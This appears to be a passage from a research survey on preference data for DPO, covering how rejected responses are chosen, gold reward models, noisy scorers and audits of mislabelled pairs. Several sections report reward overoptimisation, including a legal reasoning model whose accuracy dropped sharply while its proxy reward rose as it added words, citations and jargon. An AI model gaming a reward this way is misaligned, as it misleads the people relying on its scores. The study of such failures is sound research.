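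*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and ran DPO on four starting models, two based on Llama-3-8B and two on Mistral-7B. Sampling more responses didn't bring lasting gains on AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse as the number of samples grew, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

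To find better pairs, they took seven responses from each batch of 200: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, and they trained each of the four starting models on each pairing, which gave 84 trained models.

The best results came from pairing the best response, or one at μ + 2σ, with a rejected response at μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% with μ + 2σ over μ − 2σ, about three points more than with the best response over the worst. With μ + 2σ over μ + σ, it reached 34.63%. None of the 21 pairings left a model worse than before training, so rejecting the worst response reduced the gain but did not eliminate it.

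Xiao and colleagues also tried positions at three and four standard deviations, and found no real difference from using the best and worst responses. This result was almost inevitable, because a batch of 200 normally distributed scores has less than a 1% chance of including one below μ − 4σ. The response closest to that point is therefore nearly always the worst one.

Their final recipe takes the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this rule, more samples improved the results, at least up to a point, and the rule also worked with a second reward model. Only the chosen response changes as the number of samples grows, so the decline seen when the best sample was paired with the worst of all the samples must come mainly from the rejected response. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected response matters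 little, but they had only five responses to each prompt, so they never tested the worst of hundreds.

Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a proxy for μ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, its score averages μ − 1.16σ and falls below μ − 2σ only 11% of the time. The worst response would average μ − 2σ in a batch of about 27. The recipe's success therefore suggests that the rejected response's exact position isn't critical, as long as it is clearly worse than the chosen one and isn't the worst of a very large batch.

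### Rejected responses that are too good

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) looked at the opposite mistake. They collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models and tried nine ways of picking two responses per prompt. A large Qwen model scored the responses from 1 to 5. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on each resulting dataset, and separately trained a reward model.

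Double Thompson Sampling, one of the nine methods, comes from research on choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It draws two sets of plausible rewards from an uncertain reward model and takes the top response from each, so it usually compares two strong answers. Melikidze and colleagues proposed a reversed version that takes the top response from one set and the bottom response from the other.

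The table shows the mean scores of the responses and the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy gain is averaged over GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2.0. The reward-model gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was picked | Chosen | Rejected | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
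| Best of four against random | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two random responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Reversed Thompson Sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Best of 30 against worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

Double Thompson Sampling found excellent chosen responses, but the policy gained little because the rejected responses were excellent too. Reversing the second pick lowered the rejected score from 4.58 to 1.97 and raised the gain from 2.3 to 12.7 points, even though the chosen responses were slightly worse. Pairing the best of four responses with a random one did no better than pairing two random responses, although its chosen responses scored higher. *RS-DPO* also found that pairing the best response with a random one gave poor results.

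Once the rejected score is below about 3, the differences are small. The reversed method's apparent 1.6-point lead over best against worst mostly disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. Its average gain was then 11.4 points, compared with 11.1 for best against worst. These results support a clear gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but they don't show where the rejected response becomes too poor. Geng and colleagues also found that the benefit of a wider gap levels off.

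Most of the gains came on AlpacaEval, where the reversed method added 25.9 points, compared with 5.5 on GSM8K and 5.0 on IFEval. Pairing the best response with the worst lowered the IFEval score by 1.6 points, which may mean that extreme pairs teach little about following exact instructions, though IFEval was also the noisiest of the four benchmarks across repeated runs of the reversed method.

The damage from strong rejected responses also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with Identity Preference Optimization and SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses length-adjusted likelihoods and no reference policy. Double Thompson Sampling, two random responses, and best of four against random all did much better relative to the other rules with these methods than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

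### Rejected programs from smaller models

In this dataset, the lowest-scoring responses probably came mostly from weak models, which also write differently from stronger ones. Programming tasks allow a cleaner test, because code can confirm that a rejected response is wrong, whichever model wrote it.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programs written by GPT-4o, then ran DPO on 24,248 more prompts. For each fine-tuned model, they varied only the source of the rejected programs, keeping the prompts, chosen programs and training settings the same. Every chosen program passed its tests, and every rejected one failed at least one test.

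Builders of preference datasets often use the student's failures as rejected responses, on the theory that a model should learn from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues took these failures from either the original student or its fine-tuned version, and compared them with failures from smaller Qwen models. Each trained student then wrote four programs for each of 5,000 new problems, and the table shows the percentage that passed their tests.

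| Student | Fine-tuning on chosen programs only | Own failures, original model | Own failures, fine-tuned model | Failures of smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

Rejected programs from every smaller model worked better than the student's own. For the three smaller students, adding their own failures was worse than using no rejected programs. The smaller models also needed only 1% to 50% as much computation as the student, by the paper's estimate.

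In another experiment, Cai and colleagues replaced the 14B student's own failures with those of Llama-3.2-1B, a quarter at a time. The pass rate rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. About half of the improvement came from the first quarter, so someone who already has a dataset of the student's own failures could get much of the benefit by replacing only some of them.

The advantage is smaller when each student writes only its most likely program instead of four random samples, and it disappears for the 72B student. That student's pass rate is 68.3% with its own original failures as the rejected programs and between 68.1% and 68.6% with those of smaller models. For this student, rejected programs from smaller models seem to make sampled answers more reliable without improving its most likely answer.

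Maths problems gave weaker evidence in the same direction. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14B student scored 81.3% with its own original failures and between 82.0% and 83.2% with those of smaller Qwen models. Failures from Llama models raised its score to as much as 84.6%. For the 72B student, failures from three of the four smaller Qwen models did no better than its own, which gave 91.8%.

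#### Shuffled and mismatched programs

A rejected program could help because it contains a specific mistake to avoid, or just because it gives the model some bad text to move away from. Cai and colleagues tested this by damaging the rejected programs in stages. They first paired real failed programs with the wrong prompts, changing only the function name to match. They then shuffled the tokens inside those programs, and finally replaced them with gibberish of the same length.

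| Student | No rejected response | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Real code, wrong prompt | Real code, right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Gibberish, the poorest possible response, added almost nothing for three of the four students. Real code attached to the wrong prompt gave more than half of the full benefit in every case, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a mistake specific to the prompt. Even shuffled code beat gibberish by 0.5 to 0.7 points, a small difference but a consistent one across all four students.

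The result makes more sense if we think of a rejected response as changing parameters that the student uses for every prompt, rather than as a wrong answer to one question. Training the student away from the way a weak model writes code can therefore affect every program it writes.

#### Unlikely rejected programs

Cai and colleagues think that the student's own failures work badly as rejected responses because the reference policy, which is the fine-tuned student, already assigns them high probability. The 14B student's own failures had a typical probability of about 92% per token, compared with about 68% for failures from the 0.5B model. At every student size, sources with more likely failures led to lower pass rates, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. But each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, and the student's own failures strongly influence it.

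A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the source the same. Each source wrote eight candidate programs for each prompt. Cai and colleagues made three datasets from these programs by favouring those with low likelihood under the 14B student's reference policy, favouring those with high likelihood, or choosing at random. They kept a prompt only if the three selected programs passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length. This separates likelihood from test score as closely as any experiment has so far.

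Less likely programs gave better results than more likely ones for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. The difference was largest for the 1.5B model (63.14% against 61.88%).

A small example illustrates their explanation. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program returns `max(xs)`. One wrong program returns `min(xs)`. Another returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which is wrong only when every number is negative. Training the model to prefer the correct program to `min(xs)` teaches it to pick the largest number. Training it to prefer the correct program to `max(0, max(xs))` teaches it only to leave out the zero, because both programs pick the largest number.

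Near misses aren't always less useful, however. A student that already knows to pick the largest number but tends to add the zero would learn more from the second pair. The students in the experiment gained more from broad contrasts than from fine ones, but this may not hold for a student that has nearly mastered the task.

### Rejected responses that are too easy

The main argument for a rejected response closer in quality to the chosen one is that DPO soon stops learning from an easy pair. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) make this point in *Instruction Quality Matters* about prompts that produce trivial failures. Once the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 4, a pair's weight $w$ in the DPO gradient is only 0.018. If the rejected response is nonsense, the policy can reach that gap by making the nonsense less likely, without learning much about what makes the chosen response good.

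This problem is worse when the rejected response is already unlikely under the model. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's score for that token is $1-p$, which is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for one the model is almost certain to write. The log-probability of an unlikely response can therefore fall very fast, and it has no lower limit.

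Two of the earlier results fit this argument. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, gibberish responses became less likely faster than any real code did, but training against them barely improved the student models. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, but not the best model. They suspect overfitting, though pairs that are too easy for the policy to separate would produce the same pattern.

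Lee and colleagues' own experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response's quality. They had the model write two responses to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and scored both with a reward model. If the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the prompt, and the model responded again. After DPO on the resulting pairs, Llama-3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 18.78%, compared with 11.90% with the original prompts. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 14.60% and 12.95%.

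Clearer prompts improved both the worst and the best responses, so improvements in the chosen responses could explain the whole gain. The threshold was also high enough that about 70% of the original responses scored below it, so at least that share of the prompts qualified for rewriting. People who compared the prompts found that 88.4% of the rewritten ones kept the main intent of the original, so some of the rest asked for something else.

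Dropping the low-scoring examples instead of rewriting the prompts gave Llama-3-8B a win rate of 9.00%, lower than training on all the examples. Keeping the easy pairs was better in this case, even though such pairs may teach the model little.

### Choosing the rejected response that the policy favours

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from a different theory of what the rejected response is for. They treat preference training as fitting a probability model in which a response's probability is proportional to $\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)}$, where μ is a distribution that one can sample from and $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward. Making the chosen response $y_c$ as probable as possible means minimising

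$$-\hat r(x,y_c) + \log Z(x).$$

As usual, $Z(x)$ covers every possible response, so they estimate it from the chosen response and $M$ others. The loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_c)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_c)}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}.$$

With $M=1$, this is exactly the DPO loss, and the single extra response is the rejected one. In this view, the rejected response is a sample for estimating a sum, and the most useful samples are those that contribute most to it. MC-PO therefore picks a rejected response from a fixed set of candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Three candidates with implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −2 would have chances of about 71%, 26% and 4%. These chances change as the policy changes.

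Chen and colleagues report that MC-PO beats existing methods on standard benchmarks. They also argue that a rejected response with a high implicit reward increases the weight $w$ and so gives a larger gradient.

That part of the argument is open to doubt, because a hard pair can have a large weight and still produce a small step. The gradient also contains the factor $g_c - g_r$, which shrinks as the two responses become more alike. Larger steps also aren't necessarily more useful. Cai and colleagues found that failures from a 7B model and from the original 14B student produced average gradients of almost the same size per token, yet the resulting 14B students scored two points apart.

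MC-PO also starts out very close to pairing the best response with a random one, a rule that did badly elsewhere. All the implicit rewards are zero before training, so in the first round every candidate is equally likely to be drawn as the rejected response. Unlike that rule, the printed algorithm can also draw the chosen response itself, which produces a pair with nothing to learn from. The method differs further only once the policy has begun to favour some candidates.

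The implicit reward measures how much a response's likelihood has changed since training began, not how likely the response is, although Chen and colleagues move from one to the other. A response that the reference policy wrote often, and that the trained policy still writes equally often, has an implicit reward of zero. MC-PO therefore looks for bad responses that training is making more common, and these seem worth correcting whatever one thinks of the student's original mistakes.

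### A large score gap in a small difference

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put score and difference into one measure. They reason that two responses can differ in ways that matter, such as accuracy, and in ways that don't, such as the number of emojis. The best pairs have a large difference in reward packed into a small difference in text. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

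Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair with a reward gap of 0.03 and a total distance of 300 scores higher than one with a gap of 0.04 and a distance of 500, because its reward gap is larger relative to its distance.

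They trained small Llama and Gemma models on pairs from several sources and compared the average DCRM of each dataset with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59. Of the separate parts of DCRM, the reward gap correlated positively with improvement (0.43), while the edit distance (−0.51) and the difference in log-probability (−0.55) correlated negatively.

These correlations partly reflect where the responses came from. Pairs from a single model had the highest DCRM, and pairs in which Gemma-2-9B's response was always chosen over Mistral-7B's had the lowest. Training on the latter lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate from 14.15% to 10.31%. When a reward model labelled the same responses, so that Mistral's was sometimes chosen, the win rate rose to 20.01%. The edit distance was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the labels. This is what one would expect from Curci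 and colleagues' findings on pairs from two fixed models.

Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to select pairs. Their best-of-$N^2$ method considers every pairing of the available responses and picks the one with the highest DCRM, instead of the one with the largest reward gap. For Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, this reduced the average reward gap by 15% and the edit distance by 18%, and nearly halved the difference in log-probability. They report better performance in every setting they tried.

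Edit distance tends to grow with length, so DCRM favours short responses. Edit distance also dominates the sum in the denominator, at 434 compared with 120 for log-probability in the Llama-3.2-1B data before reselection. A small difference between responses can also cause problems, such as the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found, although edit distance didn't predict it.

### Which property matters for which task

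For open-ended conversation, the evidence favours a rejected response that scores clearly lower than the chosen one but is otherwise fairly similar. A simple way to get such a pair is to sample both responses from the same model. The worst of about five samples is a reasonable choice for the rejected response, but the worst of a hundred is probably too extreme. No experiment on conversation has yet separately varied the rejected response's score, its likelihood and its difference from the chosen response, so extreme rejected responses may do badly because they are unlikely or strange rather than because they score low.

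For code, a rejected response scores low enough if it fails its tests. Among failing programs, the less likely ones make better rejected responses, provided that they still look like code. But likelihood doesn't fully explain why the source of the failures matters. In the selection experiment, the less likely failures of the original 14B student had the same average log-probability per token as randomly selected failures of the 3B model, yet training on the 14B failures gave a pass rate of 59.9%, compared with 62.9% for the 3B failures. Something else about the smaller model's programs accounts for the difference, and Cai and colleagues haven't identified it.

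Results for code and conversation conflict on whether rejected responses should be much less likely than chosen ones. In a controlled experiment on code, Cai and colleagues got better results by making rejected programs less likely while keeping the chosen ones the same. Across conversation datasets, Huang and Goyal found that a large difference in log-probability between the two responses correlated with worse results. The experiment deserves more weight, but only for code. The results may conflict because unit tests identify the better program however strange the other one looks, while style can have more effect on a reward model's comparison when the two answers are very different.

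Reward models need more variety in their training pairs than policies do. Melikidze and colleagues found that two random responses were almost as good for training a reward model as a carefully chosen pair of one strong and one weak response, while the Qwen pairs that worked best for the policy were by far the worst for the reward model. A reward model has to compare responses of every quality from many sources, and sometimes both responses are good. It can't learn to do that from pairs in which one particular model always loses.

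## How far can the gold standard be trusted?

Dataset builders rely on a scorer when they pick rejected responses by score, and researchers rely on one when they use a judge to grade the trained model. Some builders use no scorer and assume that an answer from a person or a stronger model is good. If the scorer or the assumption is wrong, some pairs will be mislabeled, and grading the trained model by the same standard won't reveal the error.

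### A reward model treated as the truth

People can't judge every response in a large experiment, so researchers often use a gold reward model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced the usual design, which has four steps.

1. Choose a large reward model as the gold model. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.
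2. Sample pairs of responses from a policy and mark the one with the higher gold score as chosen. They labelled 100,000 pairs this way.
3. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Use a proxy to select responses or train a policy, then grade the results with the gold model.

The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this.

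This design gives every pair a known right answer. Labels are also very easy to produce, so an experimenter can vary the amount of data, flip a known share of the labels, or measure how far a proxy has drifted from the gold model. Morimura and colleagues used this design to test filtered DPO.

The design can't show whether the gold model's scores match human judgement. If the gold model overrates long answers, a method that makes answers longer will appear to work. The labels are also more consistent than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as chosen, however small the difference, because labels drawn at random gave noisier results. Human judges disagree with each other, and their preferences can be circular, which a single score can't reproduce.

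Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that a response is better than that policy's average, not that it is good in absolute terms.

### Selecting with a noisy score

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, and let $v$ be the variance of the noise relative to the variance of quality. A response whose score is $s$ above the mean then has an expected true quality of $s/(1+v)$ above the mean. If the best of $N$ normal draws lies on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, the best of $N$ responses by score has an average true quality of

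$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. The table also shows how often such a scorer would put two random responses in the right order.

| Noise variance relative to quality variance | Random pairs in the right order | True quality, best of 16 | True quality, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.79 | 1.12 |

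When noise and quality have equal variance, the response with the best score out of 100 has a true quality averaging 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer would reach 1.77 with 16 samples. The chosen response looks better than it is because its score averages 3.55, and half of that is noise. The response with the worst score is likewise better than its score suggests, so pairing the best with the worst gives an average true gap of 3.55 instead of 5.02.

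Equal variance isn't a pessimistic assumption, because it implies that the scorer orders 75% of random pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues' reward model was slightly less accurate than that on human-labelled pairs, though some of its apparent mistakes were probably errors in the human labels.

With this kind of noise, drawing more samples always helps, but more slowly than it would with a perfect scorer. More samples can do harm if the scorer makes its worst errors on the responses it scores highest. Suppose that 1% of responses contain a trick that earns the top score, that the quality of these responses is two standard deviations below average, and that the scorer is otherwise perfect. A batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a trick response, and the selected response averages 1.21 standard deviations above the mean. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance, and the selected response averages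 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, which is worse than picking at random.

### When higher scores mean worse responses

Optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that Gao and colleagues found it throughout their experiments, though larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

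*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a small set of possible outputs. A single random output has an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, best-of-N selection raises this to about 0.68, then drives it towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single bad output. With another proxy, the true reward falls from the start. Both proxies' scores rise, so a builder who sees only those scores can't tell the two cases apart.

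Researchers still use the gold design, now with larger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It reports that a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fits well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so if gains follow this curve, 500 times as much labelling brings a modest improvement.

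*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with two alternatives, using batches of up to 405 responses. Of the three, the standard model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold model scored those picks lowest. The gold model's name suggests that it was trained on data from the same collection as the other three, so the test may miss errors it shares with them.

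Questions with known answers avoid that problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a legal reasoning model and grades the model on whether its answers are correct. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, as the model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling early in training, dropping from 50% to 33% on a smaller held-out set between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09.

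Averaging several reward models helps because they don't all make the same mistakes. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this only reduces the problem, and that organisations typically train just one reward model per domain. A more direct check, proposed in *Whether or Where?* (2026), is to audit how a scorer's ranking relates to true utility within the fixed pool of candidates it selects from, especially at the extremes. This matters because a scorer can be right about most pairs and still be wrong about the top few responses in a large batch.

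### Using one model to select and to grade

If one reward model both selects the pairs and grades the trained policy, the grade includes its selection errors. In the example with equal variances, the best of 100 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and its score includes another 1.77 of error. Suppose a policy learned to write responses exactly like these. The same reward model would report a gain of 3.55, twice the real one. If a second grader's errors have a correlation of $c$ with the first one's, and are equally large, it would report

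$$1.77\,(1+c).$$

A grader with unrelated errors would measure the average gain correctly, while one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would measure it as 2.66. A different reward model therefore helps less if it was trained on the same data or overrates the same things.

This is the worst case because a policy can learn errors that follow a pattern, such as extra credit for length or a confident tone, but not truly random ones. Patterned errors are also the ones that several graders are most likely to share.

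A policy's win rate can depend heavily on the grader. In Liu and colleagues' results, the RSO policy's win rate on summaries fell from 92% under the reward model used in training to 72% under PaLM 2-L. Overoptimisation may not explain the whole difference, because the graders may also have different standards. RSO's data still did best under every grader, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the win rates.

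Pan and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by grading their models on benchmarks. But the judge in AlpacaEval, the benchmark where improving the chosen responses helped most, may overrate some of the same features as the reward model that sorted the responses.

### Reference answers that nobody compared

A dataset builder can avoid scorers by marking an expert's answer as chosen and a model's answer as rejected. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* to align a model with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts labelled responses from three models as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one response was unacceptable, they wrote, edited or approved a better answer, which became the chosen response, and the unacceptable ones became the rejected responses. Of the 5,386 pairs, 4,899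 (91.0%) have an expert-written chosen response. Nobody separately compared the two responses in a pair.

The assumption is safer here than in most datasets, because the rejected responses had failed an absolute judgement and other experts reviewed the chosen ones. But these checks don't guarantee general quality. On criteria such as clarity and completeness, Gemma 3 27B rated 0.8% of one team's curated answers poor or very poor, compared with 9.3% and 4.1% for the other two teams. Team leads reviewed the low-rated answers again, so the released versions may be better. A low rating also doesn't mean that an answer misrepresented the framework, because the ratings didn't cover that.

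The experts also disagreed about which answers met their own standard. The three team leads who had shaped the framework compared the trained models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. Their agreement score was 0.14, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They preferred the model fine-tuned on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs brought a further lead of 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant. The curated pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data at that stage, so this is a weak test of their quality.

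Having the same people set the standard and grade the results creates the same problem as using one reward model for both. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and longer answers tended to win. Sencar and colleagues point out that the framework asks for context and careful distinctions, which make answers longer, but they accept that length itself may have influenced the graders.

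Reference answers by non-experts are harder to defend as a gold standard. People wrote the reference summaries in the TL;DR dataset, yet PaLM 2-L preferred summaries from Liu and colleagues' 770-million-parameter policies over the human ones about 70% of the time. A dataset builder who paired each human summary with a policy's summary and always marked the human one as chosen would have disagreed with PaLM 2-L on most pairs.

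Assuming that the stronger model wrote the better answer also produces errors. GPT-4o's judgments differed from Geng and colleagues' size-based labels on about a fifth of the Qwen pairs. Both assumptions become riskier as the trained model improves, because its own answers become more likely to be better than fixed references.

### What an audit of public datasets found

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public datasets by scoring every response with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The datasets were the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, ORPO (a mixture of about 44,000 pairs from other public sources) and Code-Preference-Pairs (working programs and copies with bugs added on purpose).

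In the first four datasets, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. This happened less often in the code pairs, presumably because a deliberate bug is easier to spot.

Djuhera and colleagues then removed the pairs that FsfairX had flagged and trained two models with DPO. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks. Before DPO, the averages were 50.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 56.55 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

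| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, flagged pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Every average improved by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the datasets were smaller. But the comparison can't show that the flagged labels were wrong, because the filter also removes pairs whose responses are about equally good. A model trained with DPO learns little from such pairs, whichever response is marked as chosen.

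Reliable labels also don't guarantee a better model. The code pairs had the most reliable labels of the five datasets, yet training on them barely changed Llama's average score. The model's coding improved, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 55 to 45.

Djuhera and colleagues built their own dataset, UltraMix, by combining the filter with others for clear prompts, high-scoring chosen responses and a balance of tasks. UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 data, but it raised the averages to 56.04 for Llama and 62.05 for Qwen. Leaving out the reward-based filtering lowered them to 52.86 and 58.79. Applying only the preference filter to the pooled datasets gave 51.74 and 57.77, worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. The filter seems to help once the mix of prompts is right, but it can't compensate for a bad mix.

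The HelpSteer2 result is weak evidence about the dataset's human annotators, because Djuhera and colleagues made the pairs themselves by averaging the annotators' ratings for several qualities, including helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. A wordy response could therefore be chosen even if the annotators found the other one more helpful.

### Is the label wrong, or the scorer?

When a reward model disagrees with a label, either one could be wrong. Suppose the labels are right with probability $a$, the scorer is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

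$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Very different combinations give the same result. In every row of this table, the scorer agrees with 75% of the labels.

| Labels that are right | Scorer's accuracy | Flagged pairs whose label is wrong | Wrong labels among the pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 85% | 85% | 50% | 3% |
| 92% | 80% | 27% | 2% |
| 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, about three quarters of the flagged labels are right, yet removing the flagged pairs still cuts the share of wrong labels from 8% to 2%. Filtering can therefore improve a dataset even when the audit greatly overstates how many labels are wrong, so the gains Djuhera and colleagues found don't confirm that 20–30% of the labels were wrong.

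Ties account for some of the disagreement. Nath and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated the two responses equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If the builder chose between the responses in those pairs at random, a scorer that never gives ties would disagree with about half of the choices. The ties alone would then lead it to flag 8 or 9% of the dataset without finding any real mistakes.

The audit doesn't flag a mislabelled pair when the scorer makes the same mistake as the label. This is a particular concern for UltraFeedback, because FsfairX's training data included it. If GPT-4 overrated long answers when it labelled the dataset, FsfairX may well have learned to do the same.

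Djuhera and colleagues also scored the Tülu 3 and ORPO data with a Skywork reward model and got a similar distribution of score differences. That makes the overall rate of disagreement more credible, but two scorers can produce similar distributions while flagging different pairs. Counting the pairs that both scorers flag would be a better test.

Human judgement could settle individual cases, but Djuhera and colleagues quote human agreement of only 59–68% for UltraFeedback, lower than FsfairX's agreement with the same dataset's labels. FsfairX may have learned GPT-4's habits better than human preferences, or people may disagree about many of these pairs. One new opinion per pair wouldn't show which explanation is right. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. It would make sense to collect five opinions on each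 pair in a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pairs, because checking only the flagged ones would miss errors that the label and the scorer share.

### What mislabelled pairs do to DPO

Wrong labels matter because DPO fits whatever preferences the data contain. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20–40%, and one in which ten percentage points of extra noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. They show that if a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped at random, the true preference probability $P$ becomes

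$$P + (1-2P)\,\eta.$$

If judges would prefer one response 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, that response will be labelled as preferred only 74% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this shrinks the apparent difference in reward from 2.2 to 1.0. Random flips therefore make the gap in quality look smaller, but they don't change which response is preferred more often as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

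Real datasets are finite, however, and DPO's weighting makes mislabelled pairs more influential as training goes on. DPO gives more weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. This is meant to correct the policy's mistakes, but it also increases the weight of mislabelled pairs as the policy learns to rank responses correctly. Suppose the policy scores the better response in each pair two units of implicit reward above the worse one. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12 and a mislabelled pair 0.88, over seven times as much.

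Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, reduces the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the policy's ranking. It also drops the highest-loss pairs partway through training, without an outside reward model. They report that its win rate fell by at most 4% with 40% of labels flipped.

High loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong, and DPO's own loss is a poor guide when preferences are weak. If judges favour the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the loss reliably separates wrong labels from right ones only if the policy's predicted preferences are within four percentage points of the best possible fit. A policy used to find mistakes is also another imperfect scorer, and it may reject a correct label because it hasn't yet learned the preference that label records.

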